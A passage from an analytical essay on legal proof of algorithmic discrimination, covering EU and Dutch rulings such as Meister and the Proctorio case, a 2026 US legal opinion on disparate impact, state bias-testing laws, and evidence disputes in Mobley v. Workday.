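The other side can rebut the presumption by showing that the claimant's facts are wrong or have an innocent explanation, or by justifying the practice. For indirect discrimination, justification includes proving that the practice is necessary. A European employer using the invented tool would therefore have to explain why it had not used the skills test, whereas in the United States the applicant has to prove that the test is a good enough alternative.

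European claimants have no general right to see the employer's evidence. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for the same kind of job at a German software company and received neither an interview nor a reason. She asked for the file of the person hired. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-415/10 Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) that she had no right to the file, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to give her any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. The national court could also consider that nobody disputed her qualifications.

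According to *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020), a refusal to disclose information can shift the burden of proof by itself, but the court calls refusal only one factor among others. Even under the court's wording, an employer in Europe takes a risk by refusing.

### The exam-software rulings

A Dutch case shows how a claimant can raise a presumption against software and then lose. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at VU Amsterdam, took her exams at home during the Covid pandemic. The university used Proctorio, a program that checks through the webcam whether a student is present. Pocornie said it often failed to find her face and she had to keep a lamp shining on it. She complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding.

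In December 2022 the institute found enough evidence for a presumption of discrimination. The Human Rights Board's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), a translation of its press release, gives the reasons. Both sides agreed that the software had caused Pocornie some trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works worse on darker skin. She had no real opportunity to examine the program, so the institute let her rely on this more general evidence.

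The university's reply at that stage was weak. It passed on the supplier's denial and mentioned an outside study that the supplier had commissioned but nobody else could read. It also produced login records that did not properly compare Pocornie with other students. The institute gave the university ten weeks to improve its reply.

The university then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, according to Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023). In October 2023 the institute ruled that the university had rebutted the presumption. Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023) reports that the institute found Pocornie had no more trouble than other students. In one exam she took longer to log in and had to restart, which the institute attributed to causes such as a poor internet connection or her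 glasses.

The ruling covered one student, and the institute said Proctorio or similar software might still discriminate in other situations. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, objected that the institute should have examined how the software worked in general. The group had earlier criticised the professor's report at the request of Pocornie's supporters.

The objection has a statistical basis. Suppose the software fails to find a face in 5% of logins by white students and 15% of logins by Black students. A Black student who logs in eight times has a 27% chance of no failures (0.85⁸). One student's records can therefore look normal even if the software is three times as likely to fail for her group. But the institute had to decide whether the software had disadvantaged Pocornie, and the login records were more direct evidence of that than research on other programs.

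Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* (2023) reports that the institute did not blame the university for failing to test the software before using it, given the pressure of the pandemic and the university's reliance on the supplier. The Court of Appeal had been stricter in *Bridges*, where it held that a British police force could not leave this duty to its supplier. Erasmus Magazine also reports that the institute found the university had discriminated by taking seven months to deal with the complaint. VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) describes this part of the ruling only as a lack of sufficient care, and apologises to the student.

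A later complaint about a whole system succeeded. The campaign groups Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann challenged how Facebook's algorithm chose which users saw job advertisements. In 2025 the institute accepted that Global Witness's own tests raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination, and found that Facebook's owner, Meta, had not rebutted it. *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, by the groups' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, adds that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and had not shown that it did so.

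Global Witness could run its tests because anyone can buy an advertisement and see who receives it. An applicant usually cannot test an employer's hiring tool this way. The complaint also concerned the algorithm's effect on men and women generally, so group statistics were directly relevant.

Statistics cannot settle whether a difference is justified, as Hilde Weerts concluded in a report for the institute. According to Cursor, she added that statistics cannot determine which population a tester should compare the results with. The institute, which will have a role in protecting fundamental rights under the EU's AI Act, now accepts that a regulator has to look beyond measurements of bias.

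### The American dispute over intent

The US government now disputes what a disparity is evidence of. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026, written at the EEOC's request, treats disparate impact as a way to uncover intentional discrimination, not as a wrong in itself.

The office argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment by government but not equal results. It says almost every job requirement affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear being sued over disparities will make decisions based on race to prevent those disparities. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination.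 The office concludes that a law that leads employers to make such choices is constitutional only if it targets practices likely to conceal an intent to discriminate.

It would therefore change what each side has to show:

| Step | What the office would require |
|---|---|
| Disparity | Proof that the practice itself, and not outside factors or other practices, caused the gap |
| Justification | Only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose |
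| Alternative | Proof that another practice would work equally well, counting its cost and other burdens |

Background checks, aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements would all be presumptively job related.

Supporters of the older view rely on the statute and on *Griggs*, in which the U.S. Supreme Court required no proof of discriminatory intent. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991 and placed the burden of proving business necessity on employers, overriding part of *Wards Cove*. Presuming that ordinary requirements are job related appears to move much of that burden back to applicants. The presumption would even cover high-school diplomas, the requirement that the company in *Griggs* failed to justify.

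The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of deliberate discrimination, regardless of what the trial court found. The company had segregated its jobs by race, and it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. This history makes the result in *Griggs* easier to reconcile with the office's opinion, but the Supreme Court's stated reasoning did not depend on any suspicion of deliberate discrimination.

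The Justice Department once defended a stricter legal standard. In *Lanning*, women challenged a running test for transit police in Philadelphia. An appeals court held that a cut-off with a disparate impact must measure the minimum qualifications needed to do the job. In the *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, Waxman, Lee and colleagues urged the Supreme Court not to take up the employer's appeal.

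The invented hiring tool could fail under the *Lanning* test and pass under the new one. About 47% of applicants with a career gap were qualified (150 of 320), so having no gap is not a minimum qualification. But penalising gaps selected slightly more qualified people than choosing at random would have, which might be enough to make it "rational". The applicant could propose the skills test, and the employer could answer that it costs more than checking dates on a résumé. In the office's view, a reasonable dispute about cost would be enough for the applicant to lose.

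The opinion also creates a difficulty for employers that test their tools. The office treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. Yet it also says that refusing an equally effective alternative with less disparity can suggest a discriminatory motive. An employer that finds an impact ratio of 0.70 might therefore be accused of discriminating against group A if it switches to a skills test, or against group B if it keeps the old tool. Its safest course is to record that the skills test better identifies qualified people.

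The concern about pressure on employers is serious, because some developers retrain models until they reach a ratio of 0.8 without asking why the gap arose. But a standard based on intent suits automated decisions badly, because a learning algorithm can select a harmful feature that nobody chose or noticed. If the feature has some predictive value, the office's approach would leave applicants little chance of challenging it, however large the disparity.

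### What the opinion leaves standing

Federal agencies treat the office's opinions as binding, but courts do not. Title VII still contains the three steps, and applicants can still sue. They have to file a charge with the EEOC first, but they don't need its support to go to court. Even under the opinion, statistics may be evidence of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not cover age claims, which come under a different statute.

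The office rejects the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule, mainly because it says they demand far more than Title VII does after a tester finds a disparity. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, which means showing with evidence that it measures or predicts what the job needs. The office counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for one method of validation alone.

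The opinion describes the guidelines as "still in effect today", and the agencies that adopted them would have to formally rescind them in a separate step. Meanwhile, employers have little reason to expect federal enforcement, but courts can still consider the guidelines. Rescission would remove the official basis for the 0.8 threshold, but anyone could still calculate the ratio, and applicants could still use significance tests, which courts already tend to prefer.

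Federal lending policy has moved in the same direction. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's amended rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in force since July 2026, no longer allows disparate-impact claims. Lenders still may not deliberately use a neutral feature as a proxy for race, so proxy analysis remains relevant, but a regulator would need evidence of why the lender used the feature. The rule does not affect the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in 2015, or the state laws that an attorney general can enforce, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

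### State laws on testing

With less federal enforcement, state law matters more. Colorado's 2024 law would have gone furthest, by requiring organisations that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to regularly assess the risk of discrimination. The state repealed this duty in 2026, through SB 26-189, before organisations had to comply. They can still choose to do these assessments, but an applicant who sues cannot count on one existing.

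California encourages anti-bias testing but does not require it. Under its employment regulations, in force since October 2025, both evidence of testing and the lack of it are relevant to a discrimination claim or defence. A court can consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, its results and how the employer responded to them. Employers must also keep data from automated decision systems for four years, which gives applicants time to ask for it. Connecticut also allows anti-bias testing to count as evidence.

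These rules favor reports that give versions, dates, counts and later changes. An employer would gain little from a two-year-old test of a different version of its tool. A test that found a disparity could hurt an employer that ignored it and help one that fixed the problem.

Under these rules, testing is only evidence and does not automatically protect an employer. This is sensible, because otherwise a weak test could protect an employer. But an employer that does not test may still avoid liability if no applicant can get enough data to show a disparity. New York City's Local Law 144 partly addresses this problem by making some results public.

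### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case about AI in hiring shows how hard it can be to obtain this evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and none hired him. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools are more likely to reject people who are African American, disabled or over 40. In 2024 the court allowed him to argue that Workday was liable as an agent of those employers.

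In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other people over 40 can choose to join. Three days later it dealt with Mobley's requests for evidence, including one for the group membership of the people in the data Workday had used to evaluate its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025).

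Workday may still have tested for bias despite this answer. Mobley also asked for its internal data and audit documents, but Workday claimed that attorney-client privilege protected them because its lawyers had selected the data. This privilege lets people keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court. Mobley argued that it does not cover the facts underlying those communications. He also asked for data on applicants to several companies, but Workday said it did not own that data. The court asked both sides for further argument on these points.

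In January 2026, a week before the deadline for seeking approval of a wider class action, the plaintiffs asked for six more months. They said they had postponed almost all their sworn interviews of witnesses because Workday had produced documents late or incompletely. But the judge said their lawyers' conduct raised serious questions about whether they could represent the class adequately.

On 29 May 2026 the court decided the disputes over evidence. Maatman, Brown and Underwood summarise the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, written for Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers.

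| What the plaintiffs wanted | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused | Lawyers selected the data, and the tests served to give legal advice |
| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday had no legal right to obtain it on demand |
| Workday's own workforce reports and its documents as a federal contractor | Granted | Workday uses the same tools, so these bear on what it knew about disparities |
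| Applicants' names | No decision needed | The plaintiffs had said elsewhere that they did not need them |

Workday had said in a published "AI Fact Sheet" that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that the company could not advertise the tests and keep the results secret. The court disagreed, because a party does not give up privilege over tests by mentioning outside the lawsuit that they exist.

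The ruling on customers' data left the plaintiffs with a practical problem. They had demanded the data directly from some customers, but some of those customers told them to ask Workday. The court encouraged the two sides to agree on a solution. Otherwise the plaintiffs may have to pursue employers one at a time, each with its own records and reasons to object.

The documents the plaintiffs did obtain are a poor substitute, because workforce reports leave out the people a company rejected. Giving up applicants' names may also weaken their case. If an employer did not record race, the usual way to estimate it starts from surnames, so without names the plaintiffs will depend on whatever demographic information the customers collected. Age is easier to estimate, because a graduation date or career length often suggests it.

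The lack of access also affects the plaintiffs' allegations about proxies, on which the court ruled in June 2026. Applicants know what they put in their applications, but not which details the software used or how much weight it gave them. To prove that a graduation date served as a proxy for age, the plaintiffs would need to show that it influenced the scores, which requires the model or a large set of its results.

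The collective may not last. The court approved it only provisionally in May 2025 and left Workday free to seek decertification after both sides had gathered more evidence. Workday's customers differ in the jobs they advertise and the features they switch on, which makes it harder to treat their applicants as one group. If the court decertified the collective, the people who joined would have to bring their age claims separately, and each would need group statistics that few individuals could afford to assemble. The Justice Department's opinion should matter less to these claims, because it does not deal with age.

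### Whether bias tests should stay secret

Privilege has a reasonable purpose here, because companies may otherwise avoid measuring disparities for fear of creating evidence against themselves. If a company's lawyers can examine the results in confidence, they can tell the company frankly what is wrong and how to fix it. Applicants benefit if the company then fixes the tool, and privilege does not stop applicants from proving the same facts from other sources.

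That last point is less convincing when there are no other good sources. In an ordinary dispute, both sides can question the same witnesses or examine the same machine. In *Mobley*, Workday has the model and its customers have the applicants' records. The plaintiffs can't repeat the test until they obtain enough of both, so keeping the test data secret may hide the best evidence that exists.

Secrecy may also change how companies test without leading them to test more. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias testing under the direction of lawyers to preserve privilege. If a company that would have tested anyway follows this advice, the public learns less than it otherwise would. The company can still tell customers that it tests for bias, but that statement is almost worthless as evidence of fairness because it would be true whatever the tests found.

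The law limits how far a company can benefit from secrecy. A company generally can't use favourable test results in court while withholding the rest, so if it wants credit for its testing under California's rules, it will have to disclose the results. The court in *Mobley* also considered that Workday had not used the tests for business purposes or given the data to a regulator. A legally required test is harder to present as mere legal advice, so Colorado's repeal removed a possible source of evidence as well as a duty.

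The case for secrecy is strongest for a lawyer's opinion about what the results mean and weakest for the counts behind them. A court or legislature could protect the opinion but require companies to disclose how many people in each group the tool assessed and selected, and which version of the tool they used. Some companies might respond by testing less, so disclosure would work better alongside a duty to test.

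European law puts more pressure on the organisation to disclose information than American law does. The Dutch institute gave little weight to a study that Proctorio's supplier would not let others read, and *Meister* allows a court to count an employer's silence against it. American courts generally do not hold a claim of privilege against the party that makes it. A European applicant may therefore need less evidence to advance a claim. But Pocornie's case shows that the organisation can still win by producing its own data, which the applicant may have little means of checking.
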